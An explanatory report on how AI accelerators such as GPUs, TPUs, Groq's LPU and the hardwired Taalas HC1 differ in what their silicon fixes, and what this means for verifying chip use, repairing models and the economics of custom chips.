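# Monitoring, verifying and reusing AI chips: how custom and programmable hardware differ

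## AI chips and what it means to monitor them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by large tables of stored numbers, called weights, before passing the result on. The models behind chatbots have billions of weights, and the companies that build and run these models fill data centres with thousands of accelerators. Some accelerators can run almost any program, while others run only neural networks. Hardwired chips are the most specialised, because their circuits contain one model and can run nothing else.

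Monitoring AI chips means finding out what they are and what they are doing without relying only on the owner's word. Governments are interested in this because large AI projects need many chips, and chips are much easier to track than software. How well monitoring works depends on who is checking, what they want to know and what kind of chip it is.

### One step of training

AI chips are used for training, which sets a model's weights, and for inference, which runs the model with its weights unchanged to produce outputs such as a chatbot's replies. Training repeats one short procedure a very large number of times. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a handbook on training language models, divides that procedure into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimization step.

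In the forward pass a batch of examples goes in at the bottom of the stack and each layer computes its output in turn. Morlier, Symons and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, a tool for modelling how well different hardware trains networks, write this for layer l as

a(l) = f(a(l−1), θ(l))

where a(l) is the layer's output (its "activation"), a(l−1) is the output of the layer below, and θ(l) stands for the layer's weights. The top layer's output is a prediction. A formula called the loss, L, then turns the gap between the prediction and the right answer into a single number.

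The backward pass goes through the layers from top to bottom and works out, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. These quantities are the gradients, and they come from the chain rule of calculus:

∂L/∂θ(l) = ∂L/∂a(l) · ∂a(l)/∂θ(l)

Each layer also needs a second product of the same type, ∂L/∂a(l−1), which the layer below uses in its own calculation. The backward pass therefore does two large multiplications per layer, while the forward pass does one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes three times as much as inference for the same number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes).

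The optimizer update then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In one common version,

v(l) ← μ·v(l) − η·∂L/∂θ(l), and then θ(l) ← θ(l) + v(l)

Here η sets the size of the step and μ sets how much of the previous step carries over into this one. The process then repeats with the next batch.

Inference runs only the forward pass. It computes no gradients and doesn't change the weights, so it needs much less memory than training. Computing a layer's gradient requires the activation that the layer received in the forward pass, so training has to keep most activations until the backward pass reaches them. Inference can usually discard each activation once the next layers have used it. Training also stores extra numbers for every weight. With the usual mix of number formats, Hugging Face counts 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight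 and 8 for two running averages kept by Adam, a popular optimizer. That is 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB for a model with 7 billion weights, before counting activations. The weights alone take 14 GB. An H100, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, has 80 GB, so this model fits easily on one chip for inference but needs several chips, or memory-saving techniques, for training.

Engineers can save memory during training by discarding some activations and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them, though this requires extra arithmetic. Limited memory therefore makes training less efficient more than it prevents it.

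Training and inference also differ in scale. Running one copy of a leading model may take only a few dozen chips, while training it takes tens of thousands, but companies run many copies to serve many users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that inference made up 90% of the machine-learning workload at Amazon's cloud business and 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use in 2019 to 2021. Those figures predate the chatbot boom and the shares have surely changed, but it still seems safe to conclude that a building full of busy accelerators is not in itself a sign of training.

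### CPUs, GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor in every laptop and server. It can run any software. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* gives word processing, bank transactions and the control of rocket engines as examples. This flexibility reduces the CPU's speed, because it goes back to memory for every calculation.

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, and researchers began to train neural networks on them in earnest around 2010 to 2012. A GPU is still a general-purpose processor, but it runs a typical training job about ten times as fast as a CPU. Manufacturers sell GPUs to many buyers, and most AI work runs on them.

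A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip containing a grid of logic blocks that its owner can connect after manufacture by loading a configuration file. Loading a different file changes the circuit itself, whereas a CPU or GPU runs different programs on the same circuit. FPGAs suit prototypes and products that sell in small numbers.

An application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC, is a chip designed for one class of task. Its circuit is permanent. Designing one costs a lot upfront, so ASICs mostly make sense in large volumes.

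An "application-specific" chip (ASIC) can be programmable, though its name suggests otherwise. The best-known AI ASIC, Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), accepts programs. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU*, a compiler called XLA translates the mathematical part of the user's code into TPU machine code, and the rest runs on the computer the TPU is attached to. Norman Jouppi, one of the chip's designers, said in The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google's TPU Architecture* that the TPU "is programmable like a CPU or GPU" and that Google did not design it for any single model. Google Cloud also describes programmability as one of the original design goals.

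The specialisation narrows the range of programs a TPU can run. It cannot run a word processor, and it is poorly suited to some mathematical work. Google Cloud advises against using TPUs for programs that branch often, for high-precision arithmetic and for neural networks with custom operations in the main training loop. But a TPU can handle a wide range of ordinary neural networks, for both training and inference. The computer attached to it is a normal Linux machine on which the customer can run arbitrary code.

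A regulator who learns that a data hall contains only ASICs still knows little about what the chips can do, because the term covers both TPUs, which users can program to train new models, and hardwired chips that can only ever run the model built into their circuits. Monitoring depends on which parts of a chip's behaviour the manufacturer fixed and which parts the user can still change.

### Four things to find out about a chip

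The party that runs the chips, and makes claims about them, is the operator. The party that checks those claims is the verifier. A verifier may want to know any of four things about a given chip:

- Is it the chip that the operator claims it is?
- What software has it loaded?
- What work did it do?
- Where is it?

People often use "monitoring" to cover all of these questions, but answering one seldom answers another. Suppose an operator declares that an accelerator in Dublin is serving a translation model. A verifier might establish that the chip is genuine and still know nothing about its software. The verifier might then get good evidence that the chip loaded an approved software package. If that package is a general tool for neural networks, the verifier still wouldn't know what work the chip is doing, because the package can train a model as readily as run one. The chip may also be in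 Dublin while the person using it is somewhere else. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, notes that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that rely on location.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also treats verifying a chip's location and verifying its workload as separate unsolved problems, and it lists tamper-resistant hardware under another heading.

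All four questions assume that the verifier knows the chip exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into checking the uses of computing power that an operator has declared and making sure there are no undeclared ones. Checks on known chips could in principle expose undeclared work in a known data centre, but they can't find work in a data centre that nobody has reported.

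### Who is checking whom

How much evidence a verifier needs depends on how little it trusts the other side, and three settings show the spread.

In the first example, a hospital rents accelerators from a cloud company to run a model on patient records. The hospital is the verifier and the cloud company is the operator. They have a contract, and the hospital is probably willing to trust the chip's manufacturer. It is only concerned with whether the machine runs the promised software and keeps the records private. Recent chips have a feature for this called confidential computing, which lets two parties run code they have both reviewed on data that neither shows the other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it already usable for some kinds of verification, but doubts that it would withstand everything a state could do to break it.

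A national regulator trusts the operator less but can legally demand records, send inspectors and punish lies. The United States tried a light version of this with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. A regulator that relies on self-reporting still needs some way to check whether the reports are true. The operator may have a commercial reason to under-report, and it has the chips in its own building, where it could tamper with them.

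Rival states are in a much worse position. Neither believes the other's declarations, and neither can send in the police. They may not trust the chips either: if one state suspects that the manufacturer built in a backdoor, a hidden way of making the chip misreport, a signed report from that chip gives it little assurance. Baker and colleagues address this setting, assuming a state that is determined to cheat and considering only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They propose combining six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. They say the technical layers could probably be circumvented until much more research is done, while the human ones could offer some assurance with comparatively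 little preparation.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some experts think hardware-based verification between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is technically impossible. Given this disagreement, it makes little sense to call a chip "verifiable" without saying by whom and against whom.

### Why regulators look to hardware at all

Despite these difficulties, there is a case for starting with the chips, which Sastry and colleagues make most fully. They divide the technical ingredients of an AI system into data, algorithms and computing power (or "compute"). Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and once they are public nobody can take them back. But compute comes from physical objects, and the paper's argument rests on four properties that follow from this or go along with it.

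Large collections of chips are detectable. The paper's example is a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, for example by unplugging it. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed and memory, whereas no one can measure a research team's talent this way. Their supply is also concentrated. When the paper appeared, a single Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs.

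The Nvidia figure deserves some caution. Google designs TPUs for its own data centres and rents them out, so a regulator who counted accelerators from Nvidia's sales records would miss every TPU. Manufacturing bottlenecks are more reliable for monitoring, because a company that designs its own chips still needs someone to make them.

Sastry and colleagues also argue that rules covering only the use of models would come too late for the worst dangers. Once a model exists, a copy of it can run on relatively few chips, and thieves can steal the weights or the developer can publish them. Large training runs, they argue, are easier to see than the use of a finished model.

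Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several objections. Monitoring could expose trade secrets and private data, and it could concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring. Better algorithms may let developers do more with fewer chips, which would make any fixed threshold less effective. Export controls give the countries they target a reason to build their own supply chains. Reuel and colleagues raise a related worry, that hardware able to reveal the largest private training runs could also be used to spy on people with legitimate uses for it. Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting small-scale and non-AI computing from the rules, which would help with privacy but would not address dangerous work on a small scale.

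### The same arithmetic for permitted and forbidden work

The hardest problem for any hardware rule is that permitted and forbidden work look alike at the chip level. The forward pass in training is the same calculation as inference. The backward pass has a different purpose, but it also consists largely of multiplying matrices, and a chip that can do the multiplications for one pass can often do those for the other.

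The neural engine in Apple's devices, for example, has no built-in operation for computing gradients, and *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) classes it as inference-only at the level of single operations. But the same paper explains how to train on it. The programmer builds the backward pass out of forward operations and keeps the weights in a part of memory that the update can overwrite between steps. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), some current data-centre chips sold for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia, could likely be adapted for training without much effort, although others may be too rigid.

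Even if a verifier could tell training from inference, that would not show whether the work was dangerous. A training run for a translation model and one for a model that designs pathogens use the same operations, and many data centres also host work that has nothing to do with AI. Baker and colleagues concede that under their own scheme, a verifier might prove that a training run stayed below some number of operations, but it would take a separate argument to show that this number has much to do with the danger.

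## What the silicon fixes and what software can change

A chip's design fixes some features permanently and lets programmers change others. For AI chips, six features matter most: the operations the chip can do, the order in which it does them, the number formats it uses, the size and speed of its memory, its links to other chips, and the weights of the model it runs. Nearly every accelerator lets software change the weights. A verifier can learn the permanent features once, from the design or a sample chip, but has to keep checking the rest.

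Designers give up flexibility to gain speed or save energy. Hwang (2018) writes in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that general-purpose hardware takes on new tasks easily but tends to perform worse than hardware built for one purpose. Much of the gain from specializing comes from moving less data. In their survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) put the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from memory outside the chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while one arithmetic operation on the chip takes only a few picojoules. A designer who knows in advance which numbers will be used together can place them next to each other and avoid most of those fetches.

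### Operations: GPUs, TPUs and Trainium

An Nvidia GPU contains two kinds of arithmetic hardware. Its general units run ordinary code in thousands of threads at once, so a researcher who invents a new type of layer can write a program for it. Its matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction. The matrix units do most of a neural network's arithmetic, and the general units do the rest.

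Google's TPU relies much more heavily on matrix multiplication. Its main component is a systolic array, a grid of small cells that can each multiply and add, and that pass numbers only to their neighbours. The name compares the flow of data to the pumping of blood. A multiplication goes like this:

1. The chip loads a block of the layer's weights into the grid, one weight per cell, and they stay there while the inputs pass through.
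2. The inputs enter at the left edge, one per row, with each row starting one clock tick after the row above it.
3. At each tick, a cell multiplies the input that has just arrived by its own weight and adds the running total from the cell above. It passes the new total down and the input to the right.
4. The finished totals come out at the bottom, one per column.

Suppose a grid of two rows and two columns holds the weights 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and the inputs are 5 and 6. At the first tick, the top-left cell multiplies 5 by 1 and sends the product, 5, down. At the second tick, 6 enters the bottom row, where the bottom-left cell multiplies it by 3 to get 18 and adds the 5 from above, which gives the first output, 23. In the same tick, the top-right cell multiplies the input 5 by 2 and sends 10 down. At the third tick, the bottom-right cell multiplies 6 by 4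 to get 24 and adds the 10, which gives the second output, 34.

The chip fetched each input once and never wrote a partial total back to memory. This saves few memory accesses in a grid this small, but the grid in Google's first TPU was 256 cells on each side, so the TPU used each input it fetched in 256 multiplications.

The size of the grid and the direction of flow are permanent. A matrix too small for the grid leaves cells idle, and a weight of zero occupies a cell like any other weight. Software can still change the weights, the matrix sizes and the sequence of layers. Other units on the chip handle the steps between multiplications.

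Trainium, the accelerator Amazon designed for its AWS cloud, is a similar compromise. It also has a systolic array, along with separate engines for simpler arithmetic and some small general-purpose processors for operations the other engines don't support.

A chip that lacks an operation can usually still do the task, because programmers can build the operation from others the chip has, as they did for gradients on Apple's neural engine. The task then runs more slowly.

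### Number formats

A number format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need smaller multipliers, but they are less precise. A chip's design can strongly favour one format, as in Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI developed with the chipmaker Broadcom. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from an annual chip conference, Jalapeño reaches 3.4 quadrillion operations per second in an 8-bit format and 13.4 quadrillion in a 4-bit one. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU reaches 10 and 15 quadrillion. OpenAI's chip therefore depends far more than Nvidia's on models continuing to work well at 4 bits.

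Software can partly make up for a missing format. A program can store weights in 3 or 4 bits and expand them just before the multiplication, which saves memory but not arithmetic. It is harder to make up for a chip whose precision is lower than a model needs. Patel and Singh describe how, in models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few activations become roughly a hundred times larger than the rest, and simple 8-bit rounding then degrades the model badly. One remedy is to process these outliers at higher precision. Another is to rescale the numbers so that 8 bits suffice everywhere. A chip with only 8-bit multipliers could use rescaling but would struggle with the higher-precision calculation, and its designers could hardly have known in advance which remedy researchers would find.

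### Order of execution: Groq's LPU

Most processors make many decisions while a program runs. A GPU, for example, switches to whichever group of threads has its data ready. This handles unexpected delays well, but it requires extra circuitry and makes the timing hard to predict.

The language processing unit (LPU), designed by the startup Groq, leaves these decisions to the compiler, which schedules in advance what each part of the chip will do at every clock tick. In a second article from the same conference, Tom's Hardware reports that the current version, the LP30, has no caches (small memories that hold recently used data) and no hardware for guessing or reordering instructions. Nvidia obtained the chip through a $20 billion deal with Groq in December 2025. Because the timing is known exactly, the compiler can also predict the chip's power draw cycle by cycle and request current before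 the chip needs it. Nvidia says this reduces voltage dips by more than 60%.

An LPU's schedule is part of the compiled program, not the silicon, so an operator can run another model by compiling it, which produces a new schedule. The LPU is therefore still a programmable chip, though it is probably less suited to work whose steps depend on the data than to work the compiler can predict.

### Memory

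A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must read all the weights in use from memory. With a single user, it uses each of those weights for just one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic units finish quickly and then wait for memory.

Engineers describe this with the "roofline" formula:

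attainable speed = min(P, B · I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can read per second) and I is the number of operations the program does per byte it reads. Memory bandwidth limits the program's speed when I is less than P/B, and arithmetic speed limits it when I is greater.

Jalapeño can read up to 15.4 terabytes and do 3.4 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so P/B is about 220 operations per byte. Decoding for one user with 8-bit weights does only 2 operations per byte, so the chip would run at about 1% of its peak. Serving many users at once raises that share, because the chip can reuse each weight for all of them, but keeping the arithmetic units busy would take about 110 users.

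The LPU avoids this by keeping the weights in SRAM, a fast type of memory on the chip itself. A rack of 256 LP30s does 315 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and reads 40,000 terabytes per second, so P/B is only about 8, and by the same calculation four users would be enough. But each LP30 has only about 500 megabytes of SRAM, whereas Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor. A model with 31 billion 8-bit weights fits on one such GPU but needs about 62 LPUs.

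The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured an LPU system at 3,431 tokens per second on a model of that size, while the next-fastest public service reached 870. The comparison favors the LPU because it was handling one request at a time on a private connection, and the other services were sharing their machines among customers.

Memory also has to hold the conversation. To avoid reprocessing earlier text at every step, a model stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values. Patel and Singh give the size of this key-value cache for one user, with 2 bytes per number, as

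2 · L · h · d · n · 2 bytes

where L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads per layer, d the size of each head and n the number of tokens. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 8 heads of size 128, which gives 131,072 bytes per token. A conversation of about 4,000 tokens takes 537 megabytes. At 128,000 tokens the cache reaches 17.2 gigabytes and is larger than the model's weights. Software can compress the cache or move part of it elsewhere, but it can't add memory to the chip.

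### Links between chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so operators spread them over many. The links between the chips limit how well each way of dividing the model runs. If several chips share every layer, they have to exchange results at every layer. If each chip holds its own consecutive layers, it only has to send its output to the next chip, so a slower link is enough.

A Jalapeño chip can exchange 600 gigabytes per second with the others in a group of 128, but only 200 gigabytes per second across a system of 2,048 chips. Programmers can't make the slower link faster, but they can put the heaviest traffic inside the smaller group.

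### FPGAs

Engineers can reconfigure an FPGA's circuit, so they can change features that are fixed in other chips. For example, they could switch an FPGA from 5-bit to 7-bit arithmetic, or build a systolic array on it and later replace that with a different design. The manufacturer still fixes the number of logic blocks, the memory and the external connections.

The switches that make the wiring adjustable take up space and slow the signals, so a permanent circuit for the same job is usually smaller and faster. When Hwang wrote, FPGAs also had weak floating-point arithmetic (the kind that handles very large and very small numbers) and too little memory bandwidth for efficient training. They did better at inference. Hwang cites Microsoft's Project Catapult, which got high performance from FPGAs in the company's data centres.

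### The chips compared

The table compares these chips with the hardwired HC1 from the startup Taalas. The speed and power figures are the manufacturers' own. The Next Platform interviewed Taalas and published the HC1 figures in *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*.

| Chip | Main things the design fixes | What the user can change | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
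| Nvidia GPU | Native number formats, memory, links | Operations (through general code), order of work, weights | Blackwell Ultra: 10 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Rubin: 288 GB of HBM |
| Google TPU | Size and data flow of the systolic array, native formats, memory, links | Sequence of layers, matrix sizes, weights | Ironwood, the seventh generation, released November 2025; uses HBM |
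| AWS Trainium | Matrix engine, native formats, memory, links | Sequence of layers, some custom operations, weights | Trainium3, made on a 3-nanometre process, shipping since December 2025 |
| Groq LPU | Small on-chip memory, no run-time reordering | Schedule (by compiling again), weights | LP30: about 500 MB of SRAM, no HBM, 256 chips per rack |
| FPGA | Number of logic blocks, memory, outside connections | The circuit itself, including formats and order of work; weights | Varies widely by product |
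| Taalas HC1 | Nearly everything, including the model's weights | Context, small adapters | 8 billion weights, 53 billion transistors, about 200 W per card |

### How the Taalas HC1 works

The HC1 runs one model, Llama 3.1 8B. It holds the model's 8 billion weights in mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents are fixed when the chip is made. Chipmakers build a chip in layers by shining light through patterned plates called masks. The lower layers form the transistors, and the upper layers form the metal wires that connect them. In mask ROM, the pattern of these layers determines what each memory cell contains, so software cannot rewrite the data.

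For each new model, Taalas changes two of the chip's metal layers and keeps the rest of the design, according to The Next Platform. The company says it can go from receiving a model's weights to having working cards in two months, using a process it developed with the manufacturer TSMC.

Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, told The Next Platform that a single transistor can store four bits of a weight and do the associated multiplication. He calls this a clever trick and declined to explain it, so outsiders can't assess it. Taalas needed something unusual because ordinary SRAM takes six transistors per bit. Even at 3 bits per weight, 8 billion weights would need 144 billion transistors. The HC1 has 53 billion on a die of 815 square millimetres, which is close to the largest that current equipment can make.

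Because the weights sit next to the arithmetic circuits, the chip avoids the wait for memory that slows decoding on a GPU. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic's launch post for the company, claims 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best, with a tenth of the power and a twentieth of the cost to build. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* gives about 230 tokens per second for Nvidia's H200 on the same model, based on Nvidia's own data.

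The speed claim has some outside support, since heise online tried the public chatbot and got almost 16,000 tokens per second. The power and cost claims came only from the company, and no third party had published benchmarks when the chip appeared. The HC1 also runs a slightly different model from its competitors, because Taalas compressed the weights to a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. Bajic admits that this made the answers somewhat worse than on a GPU. He says the second generation, HC2, will use a standard 4-bit format.

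Llama 3.1 8B is also a very small model. A compressed version can run, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer. Taalas expects its next generation of chips to hold 20 billion weights each, so a model with a trillion weights would need dozens of them. At the launch, the company planned to have a model as large as the leading ones running by the winter.

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, and said that it would build systems combining Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs. The purchase closed on 17 November, according to *AMD-Aktie* (2026), a German market report. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, puts the price at about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions. AMD's plan to combine the two suggests that it sees Taalas's chips as an addition to programmable hardware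 rather than a replacement.

### What can still change on a hardwired chip

Alongside its mask ROM, the HC1 has some SRAM, which must be writable because the key-value cache changes with every token. The user's text and any standing instructions from the operator enter the chip through this SRAM, and both affect what the model does. The same HC1 could act as a customer service assistant in the morning and write advertisements in the afternoon.

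The size of this memory limits how long a conversation can be. Taalas hasn't disclosed the size, though Bajic says users can configure the context length. For comparison, the 500 megabytes on an LP30 would hold about 3,800 tokens of an uncompressed Llama 3 8B cache. Taalas ran its own speed tests with about 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

The SRAM can also hold low-rank adapters, or LoRAs, which change the model's behaviour without touching its weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. With an adapter the layer computes

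y = W·x + B·(A·x)

where A and B are two much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, contains 131,072, or less than 1% as many. A developer trains A and B on other hardware and loads them onto the chip. W stays in the metal, but the output of the layer changes.

An adapter can't turn Llama into an arbitrary model, because B·A can only adjust W along a limited number of directions (16 in this example). But adapters are a standard way to fine-tune models for particular tasks, and somebody could presumably use one to weaken a model's trained refusals too. A verifier who has confirmed which weights are in an HC1's metal knows which base model it runs, but to know how the chip will behave, the verifier also needs to know which adapter and instructions it has loaded.

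### Repairing a model in the metal

Researchers often discover that a finished model gives biased results or that attackers can manipulate it. A company that runs the model in software can correct it for every user at once. Years before anyone sold a chip with a model wired into it, Hwang argued that correcting such a model might require replacing the processor, which costs more and takes longer. He thought this problem would be worst for chips inside products already sold, because the manufacturer has no central way to change them. He expected that companies would need to test more thoroughly before release, and that regulators would put more responsibility on them at that stage.

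Hwang extends this concern to FPGAs, but that seems too broad. The owner of an FPGA can load a corrected configuration without replacing any hardware, if the product has some way to receive it.

He is right about the HC1's base weights, though. Even if Taalas meets its two-month schedule, correcting a weight means making new chips and swapping the cards in every server. Paresh Kharya, the company's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs a hundred times as much as getting customised chips for it in reasonable volume. That is the wrong comparison for a repair, because developers usually fix a flaw with a little extra training, which costs far less than training from scratch. On a GPU, the corrected weights need no new hardware.

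Two features of the HC1 make the problem milder than Hwang feared. Taalas sells it for data centres, not for phones or cars, so an operator who discovers a serious flaw can take the chips offline and send requests to a GPU instead. The operator can also load an adapter, which might work well for a consistent bias in one type of answer. An adapter seems less likely to work against deliberate manipulation, because attackers can search for new weaknesses in the patched model. The original weights also stay on the chip, so anyone able to remove the adapter gets the flawed model back.

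Hwang's argument applies much more strongly to a future hardwired chip in a toy or camera that never connects to the internet. But the permanence that makes hardwired chips difficult to repair would help a verifier, because an operator cannot secretly swap the base model on an HC1 for a more dangerous one.

### When model designs change

Narrow chips do best when their task stays the same, but language models keep changing. One part that has changed is attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. In the original design, every attention head had its own keys and values. Patel and Singh calculate that GPT-3, which used that design, would need 618 gigabytes to cache them for a 128,000-token conversation, though it was never built for conversations that long. Later designs let several heads share one set, which brings the figure for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 down to 42.9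 gigabytes. The Chinese company DeepSeek then introduced a version that stores a compressed summary of the keys and values. Each change altered the balance between memory and arithmetic that a chip needs, but GPU owners could adopt all of them by changing their software.

The shift to mixture-of-experts models also favoured chips with plenty of memory. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Mixtral, an early open example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion at a time. This saves arithmetic, but all the experts must stay in memory because the model may need any of them next. The LPU has little memory per chip, and Tom's Hardware estimates that a large mixture-of-experts model would need more than a thousand LPUs.

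Running a new model on the HC1 requires a new chip. The Next Platform suggests that this matters less than it used to, because major releases are getting further apart and users become attached to particular models. That may be true for a company that uses a model it likes for the same routine task every day. It seems less true in general, since Taalas's own first product runs Llama 3.1, which came out in mid-2024 and which heise online already described as quite old when the HC1 appeared. In July 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that no single type of chip suits every purpose, but that she still expected GPUs to keep most of the market because they can run newly developed models (Asianet Newsable, *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*).

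OpenAI's Jalapeño suggests that a chip can gain a lot from specialising in inference without being tied to one model. OpenAI tested it on three open models, including ones from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and reported 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per kilowatt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), whose writers OpenAI invited into its labs, credits the result to a design that performs well across all kinds of inference without over-specialising in any part of it. But TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* notes that Nvidia's GB300 still produced 20 to 25% more output per chip package, and that OpenAI published no comparison with the newer Rubin generation.

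## What custom chips cost and when they pay

A company that designs its own AI chip may spend hundreds of millions of dollars before it has a working product, but then spends relatively little on each copy. Buying GPUs avoids this upfront cost but means paying a high price for every chip. The number of chips at which designing becomes cheaper than buying determines which companies have their own chips, and so how many organisations a verifier has to deal with.

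### The one-off cost of a design

Engineers call the upfront expense non-recurring engineering, or NRE. Salaries make up much of it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost*, Marc Swinnen of Ansys, which makes design software, says a new Apple chip takes hundreds of designers and 18 months. The team usually licenses some standard parts of the circuit from other companies to save time. It also pays for design software and for computers to simulate the chip, because a mistake in finished silicon can mean buying new masks. NRE also includes the original masks, equipment for testing the finished chips, and software such as the compiler, which customers need to use the chip.

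The most widely repeated estimates come from a consultancy, International Business Strategies (IBS). Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that IBS estimates a design cost of $725 million for a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre process, the newest generation of manufacturing. That includes about $314 million for software and about $154 million for checking the design for errors. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times gave the same figure, citing supply-chain sources. Because the two figures match exactly, the newspaper may be repeating the IBS estimate.

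Most companies probably spend less than this. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* notes that the IBS figure applies to a company with no earlier designs to reuse, and few companies are in that position. IBS has also lowered its estimates as processes matured. Its estimate for a 16/14-nanometre chip fell from about $310 million in its 2014 chart to $106 million in its 2018 chart. Semiconductor Engineering calculates that a similar reduction would cut the 2018 estimate for a 5-nanometre chip from $542 million to about $280 million.

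Spending by start-ups supports this. Innovium, which designed networking chips, had raised $402 million and had $145 million in cash left when the chipmaker Marvell bought it in 2021. It had therefore spent about $257 million of its investors' money developing three generations of chips, the last on a 7-nanometre process. Semiconductor Engineering still considers the headline numbers the right order of magnitude for the most advanced designs, so a few hundred million dollars seems a fair assumption for the cost of developing a leading AI chip.

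### The cost of each chip

Chip factories make many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. IBS puts the price of a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000, 50% more than a 3-nanometre one. Commercial Times reports the same price and says wafers made with later processes could reach $45,000.

The cost of one chip is the price of the wafer divided by the number of working chips on it. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* calculates this for the A17 Pro, an Apple phone processor of about 105 square millimetres. A wafer holds 586 of them, so each costs about $34 if they all work and $40 if 85% do. Taalas's HC1 die is nearly eight times as large. At the same wafer price, a die that size would cost more than $260 even if every one worked, and in practice fewer would, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

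The die is only part of an AI chip's cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chip production, also counts the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging that joins memory to processor, and smaller items such as power delivery and final testing. The memory costs roughly $10 to $20 per gigabyte. Google's Ironwood TPU has 192 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), so its memory alone would cost about $1,900 to $3,800. Epoch estimates that the whole module costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make.

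Google pays more than that because it buys its TPUs through Broadcom. Google designs the overall architecture, and Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch estimates Broadcom's gross margin at about 60%, so production costs are about 40% of the price. This puts the price of an Ironwood at around $12,000.

Nvidia's margins are higher. Epoch estimates that a B200, a GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, costs about $6,400 to make, not much more than an Ironwood. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Most of what a cloud company saves by designing its own chip therefore seems to come from avoiding Nvidia's margin rather than from cheaper production. Amazon does more of the design itself than Google does, and the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimates that each Trainium2 costs Amazon only about $4,000.

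### The break-even volume

Suppose a company is choosing between GPUs at a price g and an ASIC with a one-off cost F and a unit cost a. Let r be the work that one ASIC does compared with one GPU, so that r = 0.8 means it does 80% as much. Then N ASICs replace r·N GPUs. The ASICs cost F + a·N in total and the GPUs cost r·N·g. The company breaks even when these are equal:

F + a·N = r·N·g

N = F / (r·g − a)

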